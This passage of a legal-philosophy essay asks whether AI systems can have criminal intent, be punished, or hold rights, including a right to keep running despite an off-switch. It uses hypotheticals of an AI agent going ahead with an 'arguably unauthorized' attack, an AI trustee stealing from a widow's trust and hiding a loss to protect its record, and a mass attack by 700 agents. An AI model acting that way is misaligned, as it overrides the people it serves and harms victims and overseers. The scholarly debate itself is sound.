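However, a court can seize a thing without treating it as a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the United States Supreme Court had the power to decide who got the wine, though the wine had no duties and had done nothing wrong. With the same power over Lucy's wallet, a court could compensate Lucy's victims if it could open the wallet. Making Lucy a legal person would not help the court open it, because a judgment against Lucy would not give the court the password.

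Personhood adds more if people want the agent to keep working. Leibo and his colleagues imagine an AI that settles disputes so reliably that people go on using it after its owner has gone. Switching it off would be a loss, and its users would want someone to sue if it went wrong. If it were a legal person with its own capital, they could sue it. But a court could also appoint a guardian for it, as courts do for orphans, or let a company take it over. Even an ownerless agent runs on somebody's computers, so a law could require companies that rent out servers to check that each agent has a registered owner and suspend any that does not. Personhood might be a convenient way to deal with ownerless agents, but it does not seem to be the only one.

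### The act and the guilty mind

Seizing Lucy's money would not make Lucy guilty of anything. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A woman who takes a stranger's umbrella thinking it is hers is not guilty of theft, because she did not intend to steal. She is also not guilty of theft if she decides to steal the umbrella but changes her mind before taking it.

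The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI could meet both requirements. In his view, a robot acts when it moves its arm, knows a fact if it takes in and processes the information, and intends a result if it has a goal and acts to reach it. Few crimes require the offender to feel hatred or any other emotion, so a lack of feelings would be no defence. Hallevy would also hold liable anyone who used a machine as a tool for a crime, and possibly a programmer who should have foreseen the crime as a likely result of his work. By Hallevy's standard, the agent that called the July attack "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead would have a case to answer.

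His definitions may be too broad. A burglar alarm detects an open window and acts on it, but few people would say that it knows anything. Intent alone is also not enough to convict a human being. A six-year-old may intend to push her brother off a wall, but she is below the age of criminal responsibility. Criminal law can define intent so simply because it assumes that most defendants are adults who can understand a moral reason. A court would first have to establish that a machine can understand one.

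Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, two law professors, argued more cautiously in 2019 that a court could coherently convict an AI, but that the law should not punish one. They focused on cases where an AI does what would be a crime if a person did it, and no human has committed a crime that explains it. Courts already attribute employees' states of mind to a company, and they could similarly attribute developers' states of mind to a machine, or find a way to recognise intent in the machine itself. A conviction might condemn the act publicly and make developers more careful, since they could lose a valuable system. But Abbott and Sarch thought less drastic changes would bring most of the same benefits. Legislators could widen civil liability, create new offences for people who misuse AI, or require a named person to answer for each system.

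The philosopher Peter Asaro was more doubtful about the punishment itself. The eighteenth-century judge Lord Thurlow is often credited with remarking that a company has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. Asaro replied in 2012 that a robot does have a body to kick, but still no soul to damn. Like Véliz, he argued that a machine may have nothing to lose, and this argument does not depend on religion. A machine could therefore satisfy Hallevy's account of intent and still be impossible to punish.

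### Sentencing a dishonest trustee

Suppose Solum's trustee is a much more capable machine that understands the law and can report its real reasons. A firm runs forty copies of it. One makes a bad investment and takes £1 million from a widow's trust to hide the loss, knowing that this is theft. When an auditor finds out, the copy explains that it put its investment record ahead of the widow's rights. The firm can copy, retrain or delete it.

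People who punish because wrongdoers deserve it would have to accept that this machine can deserve blame, which is disputed, and then find something that would be a hardship for it. They would also have to decide which machine to punish. The other thirty-nine copies have the same character and might have done the same thing, but they did not steal, and nobody jails a thief's identical twin for the theft. A copy made an hour after the theft is harder to judge, since it remembers stealing from the widow and may still think it was worth it. If memory and character are enough for guilt, the firm could turn one guilty machine into ten by copying it, but if they are not, a guilty machine might escape punishment by moving to a new computer.

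Punishment can also be meant to deter, and a machine might respond to that better than most criminals because it can calculate. If a machine could steal £1 million with a 10 percent chance of being caught, the penalty, including repayment, would have to exceed £10 million for the average cost to be more than the gain. A machine that owns £3 million could not pay that. Its average cost would be at most £300,000, or zero if it owned nothing.

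This is one reason some lawyers want AI systems to have property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI to pursue goals that humans don't share, and fear that the resulting competition could turn violent. They argue for giving such systems basic private-law rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. A machine with these rights would have a reason to keep the peace, because it could lose what it had, and a court could punish it by taking its property. This might matter a great deal for machines that humans could no longer easily control, but it matters much less for the trustee, because the firm can retrain it and a court can fine the firm £10 million.

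Preventing the machine from stealing again is easier, at least when one firm controls it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Aguirre, has suggested that a court could sentence an AI to probation with extra supervision, limit what it can do, or order its deletion. The institute notes that such sentences would be hard to impose on a system spread across several countries. They would also have to be carried out on every copy. But preventing further harm does not require guilt. Health officials can quarantine a man with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong, and an inspector can close a faulty lift.

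A conviction can also serve as a public declaration that someone has wronged the victim. The widow might want a court to call what happened to her a theft, not an accounting error. This machine could understand such a judgment, unlike a sow tried in a medieval court. But the declaration would seem empty if the firm deleted the machine and had a new copy running her trust the same day. A ruling against the firm could also declare that she was robbed, and the firm has the means to repay her.

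The thirty-nine honest copies help distinguish punishment from repair. The firm will want to retrain them too, since they have the same flaw. If people would take the same measure against a machine that had the flaw but had never stolen anything, they are repairing it or protecting others from it. The measure begins to look like punishment if people take it only against the thief and would continue it after the flaw was gone, though to be punishment it must also be a loss to the machine.

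| Measure | Repair or protection | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | It removes the tendency to steal | It adds something the machine minds, because of the theft |
| Suspension | It ends once the machine is safe | It continues afterwards because of the theft |
| Deletion | Nothing less would protect other people | A court orders it although a safe repair exists |
| Taking money | It repays the widow | It takes more than she lost, from money the machine values |

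Suspending a machine may not punish it the way prison punishes a person. A prisoner lives through every day of a five-year sentence, but a machine switched off for five years may notice nothing and resume where it stopped. It would lose something only if it had plans that could not wait.

### People who want punishment they don't believe in

The public seems to want AI punished without expecting punishment to do much good. In 2021 Gabriel Lima and colleagues published two studies, with 3,559 participants in total, of how people viewed legal personhood for AI systems and robots compared with existing ways of assigning liability. Participants wanted to punish the machines, although they did not credit them with the mental states that normally go with guilt and doubted that punishment would deter them or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to grant the machines assets that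 a court could take or physical independence that it could restrict. Lima and his colleagues regard both as preconditions for legal punishment.

The participants may have been inconsistent. Many people also use "punish" loosely, and someone who wants a dangerous robot punished may be satisfied when somebody switches it off. Or they may have wanted the public condemnation that a conviction brings, whether or not the machine minds. The results do not show which explanation is right. Danaher expected people's desire to punish to have no fitting target, but the results suggest that people can direct it at a machine even when they see that the machine is not a fitting target. A legislator who introduced robot trials because of that desire would be giving people something they did not expect to work.

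### A defence and a hearing

If courts punished machines, they would sometimes convict the wrong one. The trustee might have misread an instruction or acted on false data. Hallevy suggested that a machine could have defences, with a malfunction treated somewhat like insanity and a computer virus somewhat like intoxication. Someone would have to present the machine's case for it to use these defences.

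If the machine can be wronged, the reason to give it a hearing is that punishing it for something it did not do would wrong it, as it would a person. If it feels nothing and cannot be wronged, a hearing would still protect other people, because the firm might have ordered the theft and then retrained the machine to confess. No human suspect has an accomplice who can rewrite his memory before the trial. A court would therefore need a copy of the machine as it was when the money disappeared.

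Courts have punished people without giving them these protections. American slave states tried enslaved people for crimes while treating them in most other respects as property. Leibo and his colleagues mention that the law treated escaped slaves as "quasi-persons" so that it could assign responsibility for what they did. The victims of that system were human beings, and it would be wrong to equate them with a program that feels nothing, but the history shows the danger of imposing duties without rights. A machine can reasonably be required to pay damages without having a vote, but it should not be punished without a hearing, at least if it is capable of the guilt that would justify punishing it.

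Hoel and Aguirre would see this as the slippery slope, in which one right leads to the next until humans can't switch off a dangerous machine. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would allow the switch even if some future AI had a right to continue existing. Courts regularly balance one person's rights against another's safety, and the police can hold a dangerous suspect who has full human rights. An off-switch that saved the machine's state so it could resume later would usually be lawful, subject to regular reviews of whether the machine was still dangerous. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify for such rights, and they do not recommend building machines that would.

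Their answer is persuasive for a machine already under control, but less reassuring for an attack by 700 agents, which might leave only a few seconds for legal argument. The law could treat such an attack as it treats an arrest, allowing people to suspend the agents at once and holding the hearing afterwards. One hearing might be enough for all the copies if they raised the same question, but copies that had done different things would need separate hearings, and somebody would have to pay for the lawyers. A legislature that found this too expensive could leave machines out of the criminal courts, have the firm repair its trustee and repay the widow, and prosecute any human who had helped to rob her.
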